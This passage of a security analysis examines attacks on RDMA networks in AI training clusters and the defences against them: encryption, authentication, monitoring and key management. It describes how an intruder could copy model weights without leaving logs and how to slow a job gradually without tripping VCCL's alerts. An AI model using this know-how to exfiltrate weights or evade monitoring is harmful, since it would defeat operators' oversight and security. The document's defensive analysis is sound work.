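No software on the remote machine takes part in a one-sided RDMA read or write. Suppose an intruder who controls a training machine wants to move its 2.2 gigabytes of weights to another machine on the fabric. Over TCP, the first machine's kernel would handle every byte, but with RDMA the second machine can read the weights directly from the first one's memory. Xing and colleagues point out that data theft normally leaves entries in software logs, but this kind leaves none. When a request fails because it has the wrong memory key, the network card drops it without notifying the program. ReDMArk lists this limited attack detection among RDMA's weaknesses.

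Network cards keep counters, but Planeta, Bierbaum and colleagues explain in *CoRD* that these typically report one total for all the programs on a machine. In that total, the stolen 2.2 gigabytes would be indistinguishable from everything else the job sent.

NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v3.2.1 (2025 LTS U1)* (2025) says that tcpdump, a common packet-capture program, can still record RDMA traffic, but that doing so can slow the traffic down.

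A cloud customer may not have these options. Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles* lists Packet Mirroring, which copies packets to a sensor, as unsupported on all the company's RDMA networks. These networks allow traffic in both directions by default. RoCE networks for virtual machines accept a limited set of firewall rules, and those for rented physical machines accept none. The RDMA cards have no internet access or connection to other virtual networks, so the design relies on the outer boundary, as premise 1 does. Some logging may be available where firewall rules exist. An unofficial copy of a Google page, *firewall policies for roce vpc*, describes logs that record each allowed connection once, with only the two addresses.

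### 3.2 petabits a second

A cluster of 1,000 machines, each with eight 400-gigabit links, can send 3.2 million gigabits, or 400 terabytes, every second. An hour of this traffic would fill 72,000 disks of 20 terabytes each. Real jobs don't keep every link full, but even a tenth of this traffic is far too much to store.

An operator could keep short records instead. The table uses assumed values of 64 bytes per record, 4,096 bytes of data per packet, one megabyte per request, and four connections per GPU. Four connections is the average Meta measured for all-reduce and all-gather.

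| What the operator keeps | Amount for 1,000 machines |
|---|---|
| Every packet in full | 400 terabytes per second |
| A record of every packet | 6.25 terabytes per second |
| A record of every request | 25.6 gigabytes per second |
| A record of every connection | 2 megabytes each time the job starts |

The request log comes to 25.6 megabytes per second per machine, which an ordinary disk can write. The volume therefore rules out recording packets and makes recording requests expensive, but it is no obstacle to recording connections.

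A list of connections could be quite useful because the scheduler knows which machines belong to which job, so a connection between two jobs would stand out. The list might also expose the local-user attack in NeVerMore, because the kernel helps create the attacker's extra queue pair and could record it. It would be of little help against a remote intruder with administrator rights, who could turn the logging off.

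Ordinary network monitoring tools also work during start-up, because TCPStore and, by default, NCCL's bootstrap use TCP. The kernel handles these connections, so the tools can record a stranger connecting to either one, even if later traffic uses RDMA.

### What operators collect

Operators mostly collect performance data. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that production monitoring relies on hardware counters with a resolution of seconds, while many collective operations finish within milliseconds or even microseconds. If a link stops for 50 milliseconds, a counter read once a second shows only a 5% drop.

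NVIDIA's *Fusing Communication and Compute with New Device API and Copy Engine Collectives* describes Inspector, a plug-in introduced with NCCL 2.28 that records the type, size, duration and bandwidth of each collective operation. NVIDIA claims that Inspector's overhead is low enough to leave it on all the time. But Inspector runs inside the job and records what NCCL does, so a packet forged by someone else would not have its own entry.

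The same release, version 2.28.7, lets GPUs queue their own network transfers without involving the CPU. In earlier versions, a CPU thread handed each request to the network card. The change makes communication faster, but monitoring software running on the CPU would presumably miss those transfers.

Zhang and colleagues built a finer monitor into VCCL, a modified version of NCCL that the company Infrawaves runs on clusters of up to 24,000 GPUs. VCCL records when each RDMA request goes to the card and when the card reports it complete, then calculates the speed over a short run of requests. It reports a network problem only if the speed falls below half the recent average for the same kind of operation (over the previous 10 milliseconds, for example) and, at the same time, the data waiting to leave the card exceeds twice its previous maximum.

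This method relies on training traffic repeating the same operations at every step, which makes recent history a good guide to what should happen next. In the tests, VCCL correctly flagged a job competing with a stream of small packets. It did not flag a healthy job, one that someone had stopped, or one slowed by an overloaded GPU.

### What the data would show during an attack

Zhang and colleagues tested interference and faults, not an attacker trying to avoid detection, although the small-packet test resembles a flooding attack. An attacker who reduced the speed by 10% every 10 milliseconds would bring it down to about 12% of normal in a fifth of a second without triggering an alert under VCCL's rules. Someone would still notice that the job had slowed, but might not suspect an attack.

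Other attacks would leave different traces, or none. The table is an inference from what the tools measure.

| Attack | Likely trace in performance data |
|---|---|
| Copying packets at a switch or cable | None |
| Changing a few gradients in transit | None, because sizes and timing stay the same |
| Forging a packet that closes a connection | An error that looks like a failed link |
| Flooding, or forged congestion notices | Lower speed on some connections |
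| Reading a training machine's memory from outside the job | More bytes leaving the card than the job sent |

The last row suggests a simple test. Inspector records the size of each operation and the card counts the bytes it sends, so an operator could compare the two. In the first section's example, each GPU sends 448 megabytes per all-reduce, so a card that regularly sent 500 would need an explanation. The comparison would have to allow for packet headers and repeated packets, and a thief could hide a slow transfer within that allowance. Copying the 140-gigabyte model from an earlier section at 1% of one link's speed would take less than five minutes.

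Even a clear anomaly is more likely to be a fault than an attack. *SHIFT* (2025) cites figures showing that Alibaba attributed 15.8% of its training failures to network cards and optical parts, and that the network accounted for 8.3% of failures in Microsoft Azure's InfiniBand clusters. If a job on 16,000 GPUs fails eight or nine times a day and Alibaba's share applies, it has about 500 network failures a year. An engineer who investigated each one as a possible break-in would waste nearly all the effort. The sensible response is to replace the part and restart the job, but this would also hide an occasional attack.

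### Restoring visibility

Three research systems put a check back into the path of RDMA traffic, each in a different place.

| System | Where it checks | Measured cost | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, by Xing and colleagues | Switch | Requests take about 3% longer, and throughput falls by at most 1% on average | 25-gigabit cards, RoCE only, requests of up to 4,096 bytes in the main benchmark |
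| CoRD, by Planeta and colleagues | Kernel of the machine that makes the request | 1.0 to 1.9 microseconds per message on RoCE, and mostly 0 to 4% for whole programs | Up to eight machines, 100 and 200-gigabit cards |
| *RoCE BALBOA* | Network card | No measured slowdown from inspecting packets | 100-gigabit links |

#### Bedrock

Bedrock runs on a programmable switch at the top of a rack. For each request, it logs the connection, memory address and type of operation, but not the data. It sends these entries to a logging server, eight to a packet, and in tests one processor core was enough to receive the packets. The switch can also enforce its own list of who may read or write which memory. If a machine tries many different memory keys, the switch can count the attempts and block further ones.

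Bedrock also defends against NeVerMore's local-user attack. In the earlier example, the attacker's queue pair 291 targets the victim's partner, queue pair 171 on another machine. Bedrock adds small programs to the kernel that make the attacker's network card write the sending queue pair's number, 291, in the destination field. The switch then looks up which destination belongs to 291. The other machine never accepted a connection with 291, so the forged packet does not reach 171. Xing and colleagues had to turn off one of the two packet checksums because current programmable switches can't easily recalculate it after changing the number.

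Bedrock assumes that the network is trustworthy, so it does not protect against an in-path attacker who controls a switch. It is also unclear how many operators could use it. Xing and colleagues cite Alibaba's large-scale use of programmable switches as a sign that Bedrock is practical, but Zhang and colleagues, who run training clusters, write that such switches are difficult to deploy in production. Their experience is more recent and more relevant to training clusters.

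#### CoRD

Under CoRD, a program again makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, for every message. The card still fetches the data directly from the program's memory, so the kernel handles the request without copying the message. The change took about 270 lines of code. It let Planeta and colleagues count the bytes and packets that each process sent, and limit how fast a process or group could send data. A local user can't opt out, because the modified kernel does not create ordinary RDMA connections.

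The added time is the same for small and large messages, which should suit training because its messages are often large. According to Zhang and colleagues, messages between pipeline stages typically exceed 32 megabytes. A 32-megabyte message takes 640 microseconds at 400 gigabits per second, so an extra 2 microseconds would add about 0.3%. CoRD's worst result, a slowdown of about 31%, came from a molecular simulation that sends many small messages. But Planeta and colleagues didn't test GPU training, and they expect much worse performance on hundreds of machines in a leading supercomputer.

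Even with CoRD, a machine's kernel cannot detect when another machine reads its memory, because the read does not involve the first machine's processor. The record of a theft would be on the machine that made the request, where an intruder with administrator rights could delete it.

#### BALBOA

BALBOA is an open design for an RDMA card on a reprogrammable chip. Its developers added a small neural network that examines the contents of each packet while the card processes the headers, so the inspection adds no delay. They trained it to distinguish ordinary files, such as text and images, from malicious programs. It detected 97.83% of complete programs and 89.35% of programs that filled only part of the data. When the network detects a malicious program, the card can alert the operating system or drop the packet.

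A detector like this would find little on a training fabric, because it was trained to recognise compiled programs. A malicious pickled object is not a compiled program, and a forged gradient is numerical data like any other gradient. False alarms could also be a problem. *RoCE BALBOA* describes their rate as low without giving a figure. A 100-gigabit link carries about 3 million full-sized packets a second, so even one false alarm per million packets would mean about three alarms a second on every link. The design's packet recorder, built for debugging, may be more useful to an investigator. It can save only the headers, and only for chosen protocols.

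A monitor could also run on a data processing unit (DPU), a commercial card with its own processors. *RoCE BALBOA* argues that these processors can't do complex work on every packet at 100 gigabits per second, because each packet first has to move into their memory. A DPU could probably still log connections, and an intruder who controlled only the server's main processor might be unable to erase the log.

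Encrypting the RDMA headers would prevent Bedrock's switch from reading the memory keys and addresses it checks. CoRD would still work if the network card did the encrypting, because the kernel handles each request before the card does.

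## Encrypting and authenticating the training network

Premise 3 of the case for leaving out the checks was that they would reduce performance too much. How much they reduce it depends on which component does the cryptography. A server's processor can't easily encrypt gradients as fast as the training network carries them, but a network card with a built-in encryption circuit may be able to encrypt packets as it sends them.

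Encrypting in the application, as a web browser does, works poorly with RDMA. Taranov points out that the processors at both ends would have to encrypt and decrypt the data, and that nothing would stop an attacker from resending an old packet. The receiving network card would also write a forged packet into memory before any software could reject it. Encrypting in the kernel doesn't help, because RDMA traffic bypasses the kernel. The protection therefore has to be in the network hardware.

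### Where each protection acts

Engineers have developed at least five ways to do this. In the table, "remote administrators" means those whose own machines don't hold the keys.

| Protection | What it encrypts | Whose identity it proves | Where the keys are | Attackers it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Packets on one link | The port at the other end of the link | The two ports | In-path attackers on a cable, but not in a switch |
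| IPsec | Packets between two machines | The machine | Both machines | Remote administrators and in-path attackers |
| PSP | Packets between two machines | The connection | Derived by the receiving card, with a copy at the sender | Remote administrators and in-path attackers, and local users if each connection has its own key |
| sRDMA | The data in an RDMA packet | The connection | Both cards | Local users, remote administrators and in-path attackers |
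| Ultra Ethernet security | Headers and data, in parts the operator chooses | Membership of a group of cards | Every card in the group | Remote administrators and in-path attackers outside the group |

None of the five protects TCPStore or other services on the host network, so an attacker on that network can still reach them. An in-path attacker can still drop packets regardless of which encryption is used.

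#### MACsec

MACsec encrypts Ethernet traffic one link at a time. On a large fabric, a switch has to read a packet's address to forward it, so it decrypts the packet and encrypts it again for the next link. Tapping a cable therefore reveals nothing useful, but an attacker who controls a switch can read and change everything that passes through it. MACsec also doesn't block forged packets from a remote administrator, because it confirms only which port a packet came from and does not check the IP address inside.

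The main advantage of MACsec is that RDMA programs don't have to change. Inavolu and Hasan (2026) demonstrated this in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*, using a data processing unit that ran RDMA in software and encrypted the packets in hardware. They also made the encryption visible to Kubernetes, a common system for scheduling programs on clusters, so that users can request machines that encrypt a job's RDMA traffic. Without such a feature, the scheduler could place a sensitive job on a machine that sends everything unencrypted.

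#### IPsec and PSP

IPsec encrypts data along the whole path between two machines, so the switches between them can't read it. A 2005 internet standards document required RDMA to work with IPsec and TLS, but according to Taranov, Mellanox did not offer IPsec for RoCE until August 2020, on its ConnectX-6 Dx card. IPsec can't separate two users who share a card because its rules apply to IP addresses.

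PSP is a protocol that Google designed for very large data centres. It borrows from IPsec but can give each connection its own key. NetDevConf's *PSP security protocol* (2024) lists goals that include supporting more than 10 million connections and more than 100,000 new ones per second. PSP was also meant to let network operators keep monitoring individual connections and spreading them over several paths, both of which encryption can make difficult.

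#### sRDMA

In 2020, Taranov and colleagues published sRDMA, an extension of the RDMA protocol itself. An application gives each queue pair a secret key and chooses whether the network card authenticates only each packet's headers, authenticates the whole packet, or also encrypts the data. This should stop the local-user attack in NeVerMore, because the attacker's extra queue pair would not have the victim's key.

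sRDMA also prevents an attacker from resending old packets. Ordinary RDMA reuses its 24-bit sequence numbers within a fraction of a second on a fast card. With sRDMA, both cards keep a 64-bit count but send only the last 24 bits. Suppose they counted in decimal and sent only the last two digits. If the receiver has just had packet 1,498 and the next one says "03", it must be packet 1,503. An old copy of packet 403 also says "03", but its authentication code belongs to 403, so the card rejects it. At 200 million packets a second, a 64-bit count takes about 2,900 years to repeat.

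sRDMA is the only one of the five that works on native InfiniBand, since the others need Ethernet or IP packets. It is a research design, so InfiniBand operators appear to have no standard way to encrypt the fabric.

#### Ultra Ethernet

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025), an industry group under the Linux Foundation, published version 1.0 of a proposed successor to RoCE in June 2025. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) explains the protocol's optional security layer, the Transport Security Sublayer. The layer's design drew on the attacks described in ReDMArk and on the other four protections.

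An operator puts network cards into a *secure domain*, where they all share a secret key. The sending card computes a 16-byte code from the key, the headers, the data and the IP address, and the receiving card checks it. Someone outside the domain therefore can't get a packet accepted by guessing header values anymore.

The code authenticates the card, and a separate 24-bit job number in the packet identifies the job. The receiving card uses this number to check whether the sender may write to a given location. This keeps local users apart only if a trusted party assigns the job numbers and users can't choose their own.

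A congested switch needs to mark packets, and may shorten packets it would otherwise drop. Ultra Ethernet doesn't authenticate either change, because the switches don't have the key. An in-path attacker could not read or alter the data, but could presumably still slow a job down by marking its packets.

### Keys for 100,000 network cards

If any two of 100,000 network cards may need to communicate and each pair has its own key, the cluster needs 100,000 × 99,999 / 2 keys, or about 5 billion. Each card must hold 99,999 keys, which take up 3.2 megabytes at 32 bytes each. That is tiny for a server but a lot for the fast memory inside a network card.

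But most pairs never communicate. In Meta's measurements of 128-GPU jobs, a GPU had an average of 15 queue pairs even for all-to-all, the operation with the most partners. If each of the 100,000 cards had 15 partners, there would be only 750,000 pairs. An operator could create keys as connections open instead of preparing all 5 billion in advance. A card that met PSP's target of 100,000 new connections per second could set up keys with every other card in about a second.

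MACsec needs a key for each link instead of each communicating pair. In *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, Araujo, Chow and colleagues describe a network design for 131,072 GPUs in which each network card has eight ports. The design has about 1.05 million links between cards and switches and about as many between switches, so MACsec would need about 2.1 million keys. No device would hold more than 512, one for each port on a switch.

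#### Deriving keys instead of storing them

A *key derivation function* combines a secret key with other information to produce a new key. Anyone with the secret can repeat the calculation, but nobody can work backwards from the new key to the secret. The Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* explains that a PSP receiver uses this to avoid storing a key for every connection:

1. The receiving card has one secret, its device key.
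2. When a connection opens, the card derives a connection key from the device key and an index number.
3. Software passes the connection key to the sender over a channel that is already secure.
4. The sender encrypts its packets with the connection key and includes the index number in each one.
5. The receiving card uses the index number to derive the same key again and decrypts the packet.

The receiver therefore needs one secret where it would otherwise need 99,999. The sender still needs a key for each connection it uses.

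sRDMA can do something similar at both ends. The cards share one key for a protection domain and derive each connection's key from it, using both cards' addresses and queue pair numbers. The table applies Taranov's figures, which assume 16-byte keys, to a card with 99,999 connections.

| Scheme | Keys | Counters | Total memory | Extra bytes per packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec | 16 bytes per connection | 16 bytes per connection | 3.2 megabytes | 32 |
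| sRDMA with separate keys | 16 bytes per connection | 10 bytes per connection | 2.6 megabytes | 16 |
| sRDMA with derived keys | 16 bytes in all | 10 bytes per connection | 1.0 megabyte | 16 |

Once the keys are derived, nearly all the remaining memory is for counters.

Ultra Ethernet reduces storage further by giving the whole domain one key. Cards can encrypt with this key directly, but a large cluster would quickly reach the number of packets that one key can safely encrypt. Hoefler and colleagues put this limit between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets (134 million and 24 billion), depending on the assumptions. At full speed, a 400-gigabit card sends about 12 million packets of 4,096 bytes each second, so it would reach the limit in 11 seconds to 33 minutes. If 100,000 such cards shared one key, they would reach even the higher limit in 20 milliseconds.

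Ultra Ethernet derives a separate key for each sender from the domain key and the sender's address. A card can also derive a new key as its packet count rises, so nobody has to distribute one every few minutes.

### What a group key gives up

If each pair of cards has its own key, an intruder who takes over a machine with one of the 100,000 cards gets that card's 99,999 keys, about 0.002% of the total. With these keys, the intruder can read and forge only traffic to or from that machine, which they could already do by controlling it.

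With a group key, the same intruder can derive the key of every sender in the domain. They could then forge packets between two other machines, as in ReDMArk, or decrypt any of the domain's traffic they can capture. A group key protects against outsiders, but an intruder inside the job can still gain from the network, which counts against premise 2.

A card that kept the key hidden from its host machine would help. An administrator could then use the card but not copy the key, and could forge packets only if the card allowed sending them from someone else's address.

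An operator can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each job its own secure domain. On Meta's 24,000-GPU cluster, an intruder in a 128-GPU job would then get a key shared by the cards of 128 GPUs instead of 24,000. This doesn't help when a single job fills the cluster.

To shut out an intruder, the operator has to give every other card a new key. Sending a 32-byte key to each of 99,999 cards totals only 3.2 megabytes, and Ultra Ethernet cards can hold an old and a new key at once, so traffic doesn't have to stop. Noticing the intruder is probably much harder, given how little operators monitor the fabric for attacks.

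Every scheme also needs a safe way to deliver the first key. Ultra Ethernet relies on a management service for this, which decides which cards belong to each domain. An attacker who took over that service could admit any card, so it would need at least as much protection as the job scheduler. Like the key for NCCL's TLS option, these keys can't safely go through TCPStore.

### Encryption on processors and GPUs

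The worst published slowdowns come from doing the cryptography in software. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied *trusted execution environments*, which use hardware to isolate a program from everyone else on the machine, including the cloud provider. In this design, only the processor and GPU packages are trusted, so data must be encrypted whenever it leaves either one, even if it only crosses NVLink to another GPU in the same machine.

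The researchers trained image and language models on two, four and eight GPUs with ordinary data parallelism. NVIDIA had not released a driver for encrypted training across several GPUs, so they wrote GPU programs to do the same cryptography. On four GPUs, each training step took 8.68 times as long on average. The slowdown ranged from 3.29 times for ResNet-50, a small image model, to more than 40 times for the larger language models. On eight GPUs, the average slowdown was about 16 times.

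The number of separate encryption operations explains most of this. In a ring of n GPUs, each all-reduce has 2(n−1) rounds, and in each round a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. With four GPUs, each GPU therefore performs 12 operations per all-reduce. PyTorch splits the gradients of GPT-2-XL, a model with about 1.5 billion weights, into 142 all-reduces so that it can send some gradients while it computes others. Each GPU therefore performs 1,704 operations per training step.

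Lee and colleagues recovered much of the lost speed by changing one PyTorch setting, which controls how much gradient data goes into each all-reduce. Raising the amount from 44 to about 430 megabytes cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. Each transfer had only 1.6 times as much cryptographic overhead, so the total overhead fell by about 90%. GPT-2-XL then ran 3.03 times slower than without encryption on four GPUs, compared with 41.6 times before. They also report this improvement as 7.31-fold, which doesn't match those two figures, so the exact values are uncertain. Fully sharded training on two GPUs was only 21% slower.

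These results are weak evidence about encryption in a network card, for three reasons. The GPUs had to do the cryptography on the same general-purpose cores that do the training. The two GPT-2 models, which slowed down most, processed only one example at a time on each GPU, so there was little calculation relative to communication. Lee and colleagues checked their programs against a real encrypted H100, but they used only one GPU, so the check covered only the path between the CPU and the GPU.

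The overhead probably wouldn't grow with the number of GPUs in the same way on a network card either. In a ring, each GPU sends 1.5 times the size of the gradients with four GPUs, 1.75 times with eight, and never more than twice. The amount of data each GPU has to encrypt therefore hardly grows. The number of rounds does grow, and each round adds a fixed delay for starting operations on the GPU. A network card encrypts packet by packet, so its work should depend on the amount of data.

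Encrypting on the server's processor instead would also be too slow. Lee and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of 4 gigabytes per second, and their own version reached 1.82. A 400-gigabit card carries 50 gigabytes per second. Sending the 448 megabytes from the first section's example would take 112 milliseconds at NVIDIA's figure, compared with 9 at the card's full speed. More processor cores would help, but a machine with eight such cards would need to encrypt about 100 times faster than NVIDIA's figure.

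### Encryption in the network card

The main drawbacks of hardware encryption are extra bytes, extra delay and a more complicated card. Ultra Ethernet's security layer normally adds 28 bytes to a packet, or about 0.7% for a packet with 4,096 bytes of data. In the example, 448 megabytes fills about 109,000 packets, so the card would send an extra 3 megabytes. If the ranks spend a fifth of each step waiting for the network, the extra bytes would make each step about 0.14% longer.

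The delay from encryption depends on the card. If encryption and decryption each took a microsecond, the 14 rounds of an all-reduce on eight GPUs would take 28 microseconds longer, which is 0.3% of the 9 milliseconds that the transfer takes without encryption. For small messages, the same fixed delay would be a larger share of the transfer time.

Few measurements exist to confirm these estimates. Taranov and colleagues tested the latency and bandwidth of sRDMA on the Broadcom Stingray, a programmable network card with eight Arm processor cores and some hardware support for cryptography. Each packet had to go through these cores, so the prototype shows that the protocol works but doesn't reliably indicate how a card with a dedicated circuit would perform. Inavolu and Hasan describe MACsec encryption at the full speed of the link, but their slides include no measurements, and the RDMA part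 of their system ran in software. No one seems to have published a comparison of a large training job with and without MACsec, IPsec or PSP encryption in the network card.

The technical trend favours encryption. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that since InfiniBand was designed more than 25 years ago, the cost of computation has fallen by a factor of more than 100,000, while usable network bandwidth has grown only about a hundredfold. Designers can therefore use over 1,000 times as much computation for each bit they move. Leaving out cryptography to save computation was reasonable when engineers designed InfiniBand, but it is much harder to justify now.

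Premise 3 also covered start-up messages, because one server may have to check tens of thousands of ranks. If each TLS handshake took a millisecond of one processor core's time, which is a cautious assumption, checking 98,304 ranks would take 98 seconds on one core or about 3 seconds on 32 cores. With 32 cores and nine restarts a day, the job would lose less than half a minute daily.

Premise 3 is right about software encryption of gradients and probably wrong about start-up messages. It is doubtful for gradients encrypted by the network card, although the evidence is mostly arithmetic. The PyTorch and XGBoost developers who cited performance were writing about software encryption, so their argument does not establish what a network card could do.

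### Encryption on NVLink

Even if the network card encrypts everything it sends, the data is unencrypted while it moves between the GPU and the card, and between GPUs in the same machine or rack. This matters if the attacker has physical access or controls the cloud provider's software.

NVIDIA advertises that its Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware at close to normal speed. That would avoid the software overhead that Lee and colleagues measured, but they could not test NVIDIA's claim. Their study lists Blackwell's B200 among the GPUs that support confidential computing, NVIDIA's name for trusted execution. In 2025, however, customers could not yet run this kind of job across several GPUs because the required driver was missing.

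The link between GPU and network card needs separate protection. An industry standard called TDISP lets devices set up an encrypted channel inside a machine, and Hoefler and colleagues designed Ultra Ethernet's security to work alongside it. According to Lee and colleagues, no GPU with trusted execution supported such a channel in 2025, so data going to another machine had to pass through the processor's protected area. They expect this step to be the main bottleneck in larger jobs.

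### What operators use in 2026

PSP is the most widely supported of the newer designs. NetDevConf's *What's next for the PSP Security Protocol* lists network devices from Broadcom, Intel and NVIDIA, and the Linux kernel has supported PSP since version 6.18. The kernel supports it only for TCP connections, so it could protect traffic on the host network but not RDMA traffic. Support for confidential computing is still a candidate for the next version of the protocol.

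Google has used PSP in its own data centres, and the protocol's stated aim is to encrypt every connection. It is less clear which of Google's AI fabrics use it, and a network card can support PSP without the operator having turned it on.

Ultra Ethernet is newer, and in 2025 Hoefler and colleagues expected the first products within months. Its security layer is optional, so a cluster could run it without encrypting anything.

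#### Multipath Reliable Connection

The largest recent change to training networks is Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a protocol that OpenAI developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA and released in May 2026. It extends RoCE to let a single transfer use hundreds of paths and continue when some of them fail, rather than to encrypt or authenticate traffic. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), all of the company's largest clusters of NVIDIA GB200 machines use MRC, as do Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers.

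MRC appears to add no security to RoCE. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada et al., 2026) lists its features and packet headers, and neither list includes encryption, authentication or cryptographic keys. Every data packet carries the memory address and memory key, because packets can arrive in any order and the receiving card needs to know where to put each one. An in-path attacker who reads any one data packet therefore gets both.

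Spreading traffic over many paths makes it harder to collect a whole model. In the eight-port design for 131,072 GPUs, traffic between distant machines spreads over 2,048 second-level switches. An attacker who controlled one of these would see on average about 68 megabytes of a 140-gigabyte model in one pass. A switch next to a machine would still carry about an eighth of that machine's traffic. Spreading packets out also does not stop an attacker from altering the ones they can reach.

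An operator could add encryption underneath MRC, but not every kind would work with it. MACsec should work, because each switch decrypts the packet before handling it. IPsec would conflict with an optional MRC feature in which a congested switch cuts off a packet's data and forwards only the headers, so the receiver can quickly request the packet again. IPsec puts its authentication code at the end of the packet, so the switch would remove the code along with the data, and the receiving card would reject what was left. Ultra Ethernet has the same feature but makes an exception for shortened packets.

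MRC's designers knew about these options, since at least nine of them, including Hoefler, Schramm, Spada and Sohan, also co-wrote the paper on Ultra Ethernet. Sohan and colleagues explain that they extended RoCE because an entirely new standard needs new hardware, new software and years of work to make different vendors' products compatible. Premise 3 omits these obstacles, but they may explain better than performance does why the newest training networks still lack encryption.
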